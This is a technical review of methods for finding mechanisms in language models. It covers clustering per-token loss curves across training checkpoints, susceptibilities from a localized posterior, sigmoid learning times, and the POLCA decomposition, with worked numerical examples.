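# Finding mechanisms in language models from per-token loss curves and susceptibilities

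## The problem and the basic terms

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which parts of the network produce which predictions, and how. Researchers in the field usually study one behaviour at a time. Some of them, many at the research organisation Timaeus, have instead tried starting from a large sample of ordinary text. They measure how the model's error on each token changes during training, or when they slightly disturb the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They then group the tokens whose errors change in similar ways. They hope that tokens in the same group depend on the same mechanism, so that the groups point to parts of the model nobody had thought to examine.

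### Starting from a chosen behaviour

The models in this literature are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. A component is any part of the network with its own weights, in practice nearly always one attention head or one MLP. A mechanism is a set of components that together produce a class of predictions, and showing that a set is a mechanism requires intervening on it. Many papers instead use the term circuit, which means a selection of components and the connections between them.

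The standard way to find a mechanism is to start with a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, produces the name, and their explanation involves 26 attention heads in seven classes.

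Much of the evidence in such studies comes from activation patching. An activation is what a component outputs while it processes a particular text. Patching overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". Finally, the researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the information is somewhere else. Researchers repeat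 this over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with a constant such as its average over many texts, to see which predictions get worse. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) treats patching and ablation as complementary, since patching can show that a component is sufficient to restore an answer and ablation can show that it is necessary. The two methods overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists zero, mean, random and resample ablation among the ways to corrupt activations in a patching experiment. Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation from another text, which is the same operation as patching.

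Behaviour-first studies find mechanisms only for behaviours that someone chose to study. People write prompts about famous buildings and indirect objects, but not about the comma between two addresses in a list of email recipients. Yet that comma forms its own cluster in the measurements that Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) made on a small model in *Towards Spectroscopy*. The cluster may not have a separate mechanism behind it, but no behaviour-first study would have led anyone to ask whether it does. Existing methods of circuit discovery also start from scratch for every new behaviour, as *MechRL* (2026) points out.

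A subtler problem arises even when the behaviour is well chosen. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, G is the whole model, C is the circuit working with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's components ablated too. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box, and ran a standard discovery method on the mixture in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It returned one circuit, with faithfulness 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit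 scored only 0.12 on addition. So a circuit can score high even if it combines two mechanisms. The same thing seems to happen within single tasks. Of 136 pairs of variants of the same task, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant.

Their solution is to group the examples by which connections matter for each, then look for a circuit in each group. This still requires a dataset written for a task. Grouping the tokens of ordinary text removes that requirement too.

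### The induction head as an example

Suppose a document contains the phrase "Prior Art" and, some lines later, the word "Prior" again. A good guess for the next token is "Art". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes two attention heads, in different layers, that together produce this prediction. The earlier one, a previous-token head, copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Art" records that "Prior" preceded it. At the second "Prior", the later one, the induction head, attends to positions whose recorded token matches the current token, which the paper calls prefix matching. This leads it to "Art", and it raises the model's score for "Art" as the next token, which the paper calls copying.

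Induction does not depend on what words mean, so the same two heads can help predict surnames, variable names in code and strings of gibberish. These tokens have no vocabulary or grammar in common, but each has already appeared in the text after the same token that precedes it now. Induction is therefore a useful test for any method of grouping tokens, because sorting them by spelling or part of speech would never produce this group.

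Intervention experiments support this account. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites the finding that ablating induction heads removes most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. It also cites other researchers who pruned heads one after another and saw the ability to copy decline almost linearly from the first heads removed. This suggests that nearly all heads do some copying, so prefix matching is a better way than copying to recognise an induction head.

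### Per-token loss

Each item to be grouped is a token in context, which means a token y together with the text x before it. The context matters because the same token can require quite different predictions. An asterisk may be a multiplication sign in algebra or mark emphasis in formatted text, and Gordon and colleagues find these two uses in different clusters.

For each token in context, the per-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model with weights w gives to the token that actually came next:

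ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that received probability 0.25 has a loss of 1.39 nats. Probability 0.5 gives 0.69, probability 0.01 gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. (Some papers use the phrase differently: in Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, it means an average over many texts at one position.)

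Training lowers the average of these losses over a very large number of tokens, and people normally plot this average. It can hide large changes on a small fraction of tokens. If a new mechanism cuts the loss by 2 nats on one token in two hundred, the average falls by only 0.01 nats, which is easy to miss on a plot of the whole run.

### The models and their checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers need many checkpoints to track a loss over time, and most of the ones used in this work come from two sources.

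One is a transformer with about 3 million parameters that Hoogland and colleagues trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code. It has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs, and a vocabulary cut down to 5,000 tokens. They trained it for 50,000 steps and saved it every 10 steps. By step 900 it predicts from the current token alone, and it then learns common short phrases until about step 6,500. After that, the previous-token matching scores of the relevant heads start to rise, and the induction heads form between steps 8,500 and 17,000. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit: two previous-token heads and one current-token head in the first layer, and two induction heads in the second. Because researchers already know part of how this model develops and works,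 they can check a new method against it.

The other source is Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has one version trained on the Pile and one trained on a copy with near-duplicate texts removed. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. EleutherAI later added smaller models at the request of interpretability researchers.

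| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | MLPs | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-million-parameter transformer | 2 | 8 | no | 5,000 |
| Pythia-14M | 6 | 4 | yes | 154 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | yes | 154 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | yes | 154 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | yes | 154 |

The two schedules differ more than the last column suggests. Each Pythia step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so 1,000 steps cover about 2.1 billion. The 3-million-parameter model formed its induction heads over roughly 0.9 billion tokens, and it has about 850 snapshots from that period. A change that quick could begin and end between two Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

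Researchers had already used the Pythia checkpoints to study how mechanisms change during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) looks for circuits at all 154 checkpoints, but only for tasks picked in advance, so its method can date when a known mechanism appears but can't be used to discover unknown ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, which lets researchers check whether a pattern recurs across the model family or appears in only one run.

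According to EleutherAI's model card for *Pythia-14M*, a 14-million-parameter model, the download address mistakenly held a model trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026. *Towards Spectroscopy* came out in January 2026. If it used the model from that address, it studied the deduplicated version, and anyone repeating the work today with the same link would get different weights.

### Two ways to make a loss move

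The first signal is the path of a token's loss across checkpoints. When a mechanism forms, loss should fall at about the same time on all the tokens that depend on it. In the 3-million-parameter model, a token that follows from its immediate predecessor should have low loss by step 900, while one that needs induction should still have high loss for thousands of steps more. However, two unrelated mechanisms may form over the same period, so tokens with similar loss curves may not depend on the same mechanism. Loss curves may also show a mechanism only after it has begun to form. Hoogland and colleagues found that the future previous-token and induction heads started to work together before the model's outputs measurably changed.

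The second signal comes from a single checkpoint. To measure it, researchers make many small random changes to the weights, each starting from the original checkpoint, and record the loss on every token after each change. The losses on two tokens that rely on the same weights should tend to rise and fall together. Ablation also involves changing the model and measuring the losses, but it alters activations, often by removing a component's whole contribution. The random changes alter the weights and keep the model close to the original. They could separate two mechanisms that formed at the same point in training, which timing cannot do.

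*Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) uses an example from physics to show how random fluctuations can reveal structure. Elliott and Murfet simulate a magnet as a 20-by-20 grid of spins, each pointing up or down and influencing its neighbours, with a wall down the middle that has a single gap. They pick one spin in the left half and measure how strongly its random flips correlate with the total spin of each half. At a moderate temperature, the correlation with the left half is more than 25 times as strong as the correlation with the right, so the fluctuations alone are enough to locate the wall. Near the critical temperature, where correlations stretch across the whole grid, the ratio falls towards 1 and the wall becomes nearly undetectable. The method therefore works if the disturbance has the right strength.

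### The localized posterior

For a language model, the strength and shape of the disturbance come from a probability distribution over weight settings, the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w\*|² ).

L(w) is the average loss over a sample of n tokens in context, w\* is the checkpoint's weight vector, and |w − w\*| is the distance between w and w\*. A value of w is probable if it has low loss and is close to w\*, and improbable otherwise.

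The number n is the amount of data used to evaluate a setting. Since L is an average, nL is the total loss, and exp(−nL) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sample. With β = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, starting from a bell-shaped prior centred on the checkpoint. The factor β, called the inverse temperature in physics, increases or decreases the influence of the data. Only the product nβ affects the formula. If nβ is 1,000, then a setting whose average loss is 0.001 nats higher than the checkpoint's is about 0.37 times as probable as the checkpoint, before accounting for the prior's penalty on distance. With a larger product, the same increase in loss lowers the probability more.

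The number γ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back to w\*. A network's weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, so without this pull a random walk could drift to a different solution. If γ is too large, the weights barely move, and the disturbance reflects the pull more than the model. Baker and colleagues stay near w\* because sampling the full posterior of a neural network isn't feasible, and because they want to study this particular checkpoint anyway. The theory assumes that w\* is a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of training generally isn't. Hoogland and colleagues still use the distribution at such checkpoints, and report stable estimates if γ is large enough.

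Researchers sample weight settings from this distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. They use the samples to compute the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights, and susceptibilities, which relate the loss on one token to the behaviour of one component.

### From similar responses to a shared mechanism

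The approach then depends on the inference that tokens that respond alike are predicted by the same mechanism. Gordon and colleagues give the most explicit argument for this inference. They show that if y follows x for reasons similar to those that make another token follow its own context, the two will have similar susceptibilities. They use this argument to explain 510 clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M.

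But Gordon and colleagues define the "reasons" in that argument as statistical patterns in the text, without reference to the model. They argue from a shared pattern to a similar response, whereas finding mechanisms requires inferring shared components from a similar response. They note that this inference can fail when two tokens respond alike because the model has not learned to distinguish them. The experiments of Rai and colleagues suggest that what looks like one pattern in the text may also have more than one mechanism behind it. In 7 of their 136 pairs, neither variant's circuit worked for the other variant, although both posed the same task.

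A token group therefore gives us a hypothesis about the model's internals, which we have to test by intervening on the model. If induction heads predict the tokens in a group, ablating those heads should raise the loss on that group far more than on other tokens that were equally easy to predict before the ablation.

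## Recording and grouping per-token loss curves

The most direct way to look for token groups is to choose a set of tokens in context and compute the loss on each one at every saved checkpoint. Researchers arrange the results in a table with a row for each token and a column for each checkpoint, so that each row is a token's loss curve. They then group similar rows. Different reasonable definitions of similarity produce different groups from the same table.

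### Building the table

The text has to be held out from training, because otherwise the loss on a token could fall just because the model had memorised the passage. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) built a table of this kind in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, with different starting weights and data order each time, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. They took ten tokens from each of 100,000 held-out sequences, which gave a million curves per run.

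*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses a smaller table, of 10,000 tokens from 10,000 different texts, and compares its columns, which each list one checkpoint's losses, instead of its rows. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most, turns each column into a point on a plane, so a model in training traces a path. The induction heads form during a visible bump in the average loss. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. A change in loss can therefore mark the formation of a mechanism, but the researchers already had this mechanism in mind, and they compared checkpoints rather than grouping tokens.

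### How the choices change the groups

Loss curves can be compared over training steps or over the logarithm of steps. On a logarithmic scale, steps 1,000 to 2,000 count as much as steps 50,000 to 100,000. Comparing losses checkpoint by checkpoint weights each part of training by the number of checkpoints in it. Nearly all of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the first thousand steps barely affect the distance between two curves. Chang and colleagues instead increased the gap between checkpoints from 100 steps at the start of training to 25,000 at the end.

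The next choice is what to compare. An invented example has three tokens and 40 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. The loss on token A falls from 8 to 2 nats just after step 10,000. The loss on token B falls at the same time, but only from 4 to 3. The loss on token C falls from 8 to 2, but just after step 12,000. The table gives the Euclidean distances between the curves, which are the square roots of the summed squared differences.

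| What the researcher compares | A to B | A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 13.8 | 8.5 | C |
| Change in loss since the last checkpoint | 5.0 | 8.5 | B |
| Loss rescaled to run from 1 down to 0 | 0 | 1.4 | B |

On the raw losses, A is nearer to C than to B, because A and C are equal at 38 of the 40 checkpoints. For finding mechanisms, B is probably the better match, since A and B improved together. When a token's loss barely changes, though, rescaling stretches its small random fluctuations to full height. Comparing changes treats any two sudden drops at different checkpoints as equally far apart, so C would still be 8.5 away from A if C's drop came at step 30,000. Smoothing the curves first spreads each drop over several checkpoints, so that drops close in time overlap.

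Smoothing can also erase brief changes. Chang and colleagues fitted each curve with a smoothed line of 25 straight segments. Smoothing made little difference in their data, where distances between raw curves and distances between smoothed curves had a correlation of 0.964.

Some changes in loss affect many tokens at once. In one of the five runs, the model's loss rose briefly at about step 500,000. A shared rise like this can make unrelated curves look alike. Researchers can reduce the problem by subtracting the average curve from each token's curve.

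The last step is to group the curves with a clustering algorithm. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) use HDBSCAN, which forms groups where curves lie close together and leaves isolated curves ungrouped. A method such as k-means would assign every curve to a group, even those that are mostly noise. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider grouping by the loss, its change, or the absolute value of its change. Using the absolute value puts tokens that a new mechanism helps in the same group as tokens it harms at the same moment, which may be what a researcher wants.

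### What the curves look like

Early studies mostly sorted curves by their overall direction. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) groups tokens by whether their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) stagnates, rises or falls after a chosen point in training. After the first 10% of training, the average perplexity of tokens that meet none of these criteria rises slightly and then falls in the models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. In the other sizes, it falls or stays flat.

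In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used similar categories for about 320,000 tokens while they continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. The loss fell notably on only 26% of the tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%. The model had already been through ordinary training, so the loss on many easy tokens had no room left to fall. A model starting from random weights would show far more falling curves. Rising curves also occur in other settings. *Training dynamics underlying language model scaling laws* describes a stage of training in which the gradients from different examples oppose each other, so reducing the loss on some examples raises it on others.

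Chang and colleagues measured how similar a token's loss curve is across training runs. They compared each curve with the curve for the same token in context in another run, and with the curves for all the other tokens. In the median case, the same token's curve was closer than 99.93% of the other tokens' curves. Sudden rises and falls also recurred, although each run presented the data in a different order. They conclude that many of these jumps can't come from the particular examples the model saw just before. They suggest instead that the model can learn some things only after it has learned others.

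### Fitting a sigmoid to each curve

A learning time reduces a whole curve to one number. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, obtain it by fitting an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the loss on each token:

ℓ(t) = ℓ_final + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here t is the training step, ℓ_final is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ, the centre of the drop, is the learning time.

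Suppose a token has a final loss of 2 nats, a drop Δ of 4 nats, a centre τ at step 10,000 and a sharpness λ of 0.002 per step. At step 8,000, λ(t − τ) is −4 and σ(−4) is about 0.018, so the loss is 2 + 4 × 0.982, or about 5.93 nats. The loss is 4 nats at step 10,000, halfway through the drop, and about 2.07 nats at step 12,000. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 2,200 steps, and at its steepest the loss falls by Δλ/4, or 0.002 nats per step. Doubling the sharpness would halve the duration without changing the learning time.

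Wang and colleagues wanted to explain scaling laws, in which a model's average loss falls along a smooth curve close to a power law as training, data or model size increases. They propose that this curve is the sum of many short drops, each on a different token at a different time. If so, the average loss should fall fastest when the loss is dropping on the most tokens at once.

To check this, they slide every token's rate of improvement along the time axis so that its learning time sits at zero. They average the results into one typical pulse, g. They also count how many tokens have each learning time, which gives a distribution p(τ). They then add up copies of the pulse placed at all the learning times:

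−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ.

This reconstruction uses the same pulse for every token, so it can match the true rate of improvement only if the differences between individual drops matter little on average. They report a close match for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese, English, mathematics and code. For small models of 19 million parameters, the reconstruction accounts for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation in the rate (R²) across four combinations of training data and tokenizer.

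Apart from these small models, the study includes over 110 training runs, with models from 290 million to 6 billion parameters and between 1 billion and 300 billion training tokens. Most of these runs compare separately trained models instead of following one model through training. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of training data in 50 runs and the size of the model in another 60. For these runs, "learning time" means the amount of data, or of computation per token, at which the models begin to predict a token well. The 1.5-billion-parameter run and a few others like it are the relevant evidence for grouping tokens by when a mechanism forms. To compare seeds, Wang and colleagues plot the loss on selected tokens from three independent runs. The loss drops at similar times in all three, but the study gives no overall measure of agreement on real text, so the best figure for that still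 comes from Chang and colleagues' much smaller models.

### How many tokens does the sigmoid fit?

Wang and colleagues don't report the fit's error on individual tokens of real text, or for how many tokens it fails. The R² values above are for the average over all tokens, where errors on individual tokens can cancel. Their larger gallery has five "high-signal" curves from each of ten intervals of training, so it doesn't show what a typical token's curve looks like. They say they chose the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the main drop, and they don't claim that losses follow it exactly.

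Some of their other results are reasons for caution. The median drop is only about 0.8, presumably in nats, so for half the tokens the main drop is less than a quarter as large as in the worked example. Small drops are harder to tell from noise, and their learning times are less certain. In a separate experiment on modular arithmetic, they trained one model on an even mixture of easy and hard problems and another on mostly easy ones, and tracked both on the same 10,000 test problems. Only 5,955 problems had a learning time within the recorded period in both runs. The two models learned those problems in a similar order (a correlation of 0.87), but the agreement was weaker for problems learned late.

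They also find that average pulses are nearly identical for text from different domains, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every sigmoid has the same bell-shaped rate of change apart from height and width, and lining up noisy curves at their steepest fall would produce a peak in the middle anyway.

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* examines the per-token losses of OLMo-2, an open language model, and finds them noisy and varied, with "no obvious shared parametric form". It also finds that power laws approximate a substantial fraction of them well, whereas Wang and colleagues reject the idea that individual tokens follow power laws. The disagreement matters for grouping because a power law has no centre. If a researcher fits a sigmoid to one, the learning time depends mostly on where the recording starts and stops.

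A smooth average loss curve doesn't show whether learning times are staggered. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives a power law from the mathematics of the loss function without assuming that they are. When a model learns to put nearly all its probability on a few outcomes, the loss falls in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of training steps, so halving the loss takes eight times as many steps. The Pythia models appear to follow this rule. Both explanations could be partly right, but matching the average curve with a sum of sigmoids doesn't rule out the power law explanation.

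Wang and colleagues have published a million of their loss curves and their fitting code. Other researchers could settle much of this by fitting a sigmoid and a power law to the same tokens' losses at half the checkpoints, then checking which better predicts the losses at the other half.

Curves that fall more than once, or fall and rise again, are a problem for any method that assigns each token a single learning time. Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens with some of the lowest final losses and some of the largest rises in loss during training. On 92% of them, the loss jumped by more than 1.7 nats and later recovered. The method can even assign a learning time to a token that the model never learned. Of 122 tokens that were very improbable given the previous four tokens and seemed to be learned very early, 96% never had a loss more than 5% better than chance. Their curves had reached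 a slight minimum in the first steps of training, which the method counted as learning.

### Changing the training data by learning time

Wang and colleagues also used learning times to decide what to train on. They trained a 290-million-parameter model and fitted sigmoids to the loss curves of a billion candidate tokens. They then scored each text by the fraction of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They returned to step 2,000 and continued training with more of the high-scoring texts and fewer of the low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. In a later version, they extrapolated the loss on whole texts with power laws instead of sigmoids to predict how much the model would gain from each text, and adjusted the mixture throughout training. This made training about 1.12 times as fast.

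The arithmetic experiment shows more clearly where the gain comes from. The researchers resumed training at several points and moved 10 percentage points of the sampling probability from problems the model had already learned to problems it was due to learn soon. The model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times as fast. Individual drops in loss came earlier but were no steeper. Moving probability to problems due much earlier or much later gave little benefit.

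So learning times measured in one run contain useful information about what a model is ready to learn in another. But the experiment doesn't test whether tokens with the same learning time share a mechanism. The extra texts contain many kinds of tokens, and training on more text of the right difficulty could help each kind separately. A sharper test would be to train on extra examples from one part of a token group and check whether the rest of the group improves sooner than other tokens with the same learning time. Researchers have used more targeted retraining to test susceptibilities.

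### Frequency and token identity

Tokens may have similar curves because they are equally common. In Chang and colleagues' data, a token's frequency accounts for 76% of the variation in when the model learns it. Adding five more properties, including the token's part of speech and its probability given the previous four tokens, raises this only to 78%.

Part of this comes from how they measure learning. They count a token as learned when its smoothed loss is halfway between the loss from random guessing and the lowest loss the model reaches on it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats. If the model's lowest loss on a token is 2 nats, the halfway point is 6.4 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 600. A token that makes up more than 1 in 600 of the training tokens would pass that point as soon as the model had learned how common it is.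 Any later drop in loss, including one from an induction head, would not change when the token counts as learned.

The sigmoid fit picks out the main drop instead, but Wang and colleagues still find that models learn frequent tokens earlier. They also find that models learn tokens later if predicting them requires a longer context, and that they learn code later on average than books or web pages. A group with a late learning time may therefore contain tokens that are hard for different reasons.

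Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out token frequency as the reason curves group together, because a token is equally common in every run. A group that looks coherent doesn't rule it out either. If a cluster consists entirely of commas, the curves may be similar because the model learned the frequency of commas at one particular time. Researchers could subtract the average curve for the same token in other contexts, or compare each group with random sets of tokens matched for frequency. Frequency would be a much less likely explanation for a group whose tokens differ widely in frequency, such as the group induction should produce.

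### When the curves mislead

Removing frequency doesn't separate mechanisms that form at the same time. If a mechanism for closing brackets and one for repeating names both form between steps 10,000 and 11,000, the brackets and names will be grouped together. A better distance or clustering algorithm can't split them when their curves have the same shape. Repeating the training with other seeds helps only if the mechanisms form at different times in some of the runs. Kangaslahti and colleagues give this problem as one reason for looking beyond the raw curves.

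They also point out the opposite problem, that one token may need several mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism forms at step 5,000 and another at step 15,000, and each lowers a token's loss by 2 nats, first from 6 to 4 and then from 4 to 2. For part of training, the token's curve resembles those of tokens that need only the earlier mechanism, and for another part it resembles those of tokens that need only the later one. A clustering algorithm may leave the token out, or put it in a third group with other tokens that need both mechanisms. That group would look like evidence of a third mechanism. A single sigmoid fitted to the first 20,000 steps could merge the two drops into one gradual decline centred near step 10,000, when neither mechanism was forming.

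If one drop is much larger than the other, the sigmoid will fit the larger one and the analysis will miss the mechanism behind the smaller one. Learning times also lose information under Wang and colleagues' own explanation of them. They suppose that a token becomes easy once the model has learned the last regularity needed to predict it, so the token's learning time is when the model learns that regularity. Two tokens could then share every regularity but the last and still end up in different groups.

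The loss can also stay level while the mechanism behind it changes. Chang and colleagues note that a model may predict a token from its frequency at one point in training and from a more sophisticated use of the context at another, with the same loss both times.

These problems appear even in small models with known tasks. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model to add three-digit numbers and clustered the raw loss curves. The clusters largely separated the digits by position, but they didn't separate sums that needed a carry from sums that didn't.

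## Splitting each loss curve by direction in weight space

A token's loss curve combines the effects of every change to the weights, so progress on two mechanisms appears as a single curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to separate these effects with projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA), a method for working out how much of each change in a token's loss came from the weights moving in a particular direction. This gives each token one curve per direction, so a token can belong to different groups along different directions.

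### Tokens that need several skills

Tokens that depend on more than one skill are probably common. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) calls a token monogenic if its loss drops in a single transition as models get larger, and polygenic if its loss drops at several sizes. Most tokens in natural language appear to be polygenic. But this evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, and some of the single drops could be noise because each size had only one training run.

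Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) show the same thing within one training run in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 32 tasks about strings of random bits. Each task combined its own calculation with one shared by all the tasks. On the task they highlight, the loss first levelled off at about half a bit (0.35 nats) because the network had learned only that task's own calculation. The loss fell again when the network learned the shared one.

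The steps are visible in that curve because the two drops are far apart. In an invented example with closer drops, a token's loss falls from 6 to 2 nats. Movement along direction 1 causes a 2-nat drop centred at step 1,000, and movement along direction 2 causes another 2-nat drop centred at step 1,250. Each drop is a sigmoid with a sharpness of 0.01 per step, so its middle 80% takes about 440 steps.

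| Step | Change along direction 1 | Change along direction 2 | Token's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 5.96 |
| 800 | −0.24 | −0.02 | 5.74 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | −0.15 | 4.85 |
| 1,125 | −1.55 | −0.45 | 4.00 |
| 1,250 | −1.85 | −1.00 | 3.15 |
| 1,450 | −1.98 | −1.76 | 2.26 |

The last column shows a single smooth decline that is steepest at step 1,125, when neither drop is at its steepest. Suppose a second token's loss depends only on the change along direction 1, and a third token's loss depends only on the change along direction 2. The three tokens have different loss curves, but the first token's curve matches the second's along direction 1 and the third's along direction 2.

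### How POLCA works

The method first chooses directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. At regular intervals during training, Kangaslahti and colleagues find the direction of greatest curvature perpendicular to all the directions they already have, and add it to the list. They need only the Hessian's product with one vector at a time, so they never write out the full matrix, which would have about 80 trillion entries for a 9-million-parameter model.

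Next they measure how far the weights moved in each direction between one checkpoint and the next, and how much that movement changed the loss on each token. This step adapts an older method. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided each change in the average loss among the model's individual parameters, to see which ones were helping. POLCA replaces the individual parameters with arbitrary perpendicular directions and the average loss with the loss on one token. For a direction b, a vector of length 1, the change in a token's loss between checkpoints t and t + 1 is approximately

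g_t s_t + ½ c_t s_t².

Here s_t is the distance the weights moved along b, g_t is the slope of the token's loss along b at checkpoint t, and c_t is the curvature of the token's loss along b. The slope alone would be enough if the loss were linear along b. The second term corrects for curvature, which might matter a lot because the directions were chosen for their high curvature.

Computing c_t exactly for every token would be too expensive, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it:

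c_t ≈ λ_t × (change in the token's slope along b) / (change in the average slope along b),

where λ_t is the curvature of the average loss along b. The estimate assumes that b is an eigenvector of each token's own Hessian, which they acknowledge is unlikely. Since the average slope should change by about λ_t s_t, the correction has a simple interpretation: it replaces the slope at the start of the interval with the average of the slopes at the start and the end. If the weights move 0.1 units while a token's slope goes from −3 to −1 nats per unit, the starting slope alone gives a change of −0.3 nats, and the corrected figure is −0.2.

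The token's projected loss along b is the sum of these changes from the start of training. Kangaslahti and colleagues drop any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training, since the weights may just be oscillating there. Along each remaining direction, they drop the tokens whose projected loss rises. They then cluster the remaining curves with HDBSCAN, separately for each direction.

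A token's projected losses don't have to add up to its actual loss, because the weight space has millions of dimensions and the weights also move outside these fifty directions.

### Finding the carries in addition

The main test uses the addition model whose raw loss curves did not separate sums with a carry from sums without one. *Loss in the Crowd* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, tested POLCA only on arithmetic. The model has three layers and about 9 million parameters, and the researchers trained it for 10,000 steps. They tracked 1,250 held-out sums with four output digits each, or 5,000 tokens in total. They collected 50 directions, one every 200 steps.

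Each digit of the answer has a known label for whether it receives a carry from the column to its right. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the 1 and the first 3 receive a carry, and the other two digits don't. For each method, the researchers found the cluster with the highest share of tokens that receive a carry, ignoring clusters whose carries were mostly in the thousands place. The thousands digit is 1 if it receives a carry and 0 otherwise, so a method could find those carries just by separating the 1s from the 0s.

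They also counted the clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", where the sharpest turn in the curves comes, on average, after step 1,000, by which point the model's average loss has levelled off.

| What the researchers clustered | Highest share of carrying tokens in a cluster | Share of clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0 |
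| Loss change for single parameters | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |

The figure for exact loss is close to what sorting digits by position alone would give, since 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry when the digits being added are random. POLCA clearly does better than sorting by position. Its purest cluster also contains 74% of the carrying tokens that HDBSCAN grouped, so its purity doesn't come from capturing only a few of them.

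But taking the maximum over clusters favors POLCA. Clustering the exact losses gave only two clusters, whereas POLCA makes a new set along every direction it keeps, so it has many more chances to produce a pure one. Luck alone can't explain 0.973, because the minimum cluster size was 150 tokens. Still, the maximum measures only the best cluster, and a researcher without the labels wouldn't know which cluster that was. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their clustering settings and type of direction partly by how well they worked on this task. A stricter test would fix these choices in advance, pick a cluster using one set of sums, and measure its purity on another.

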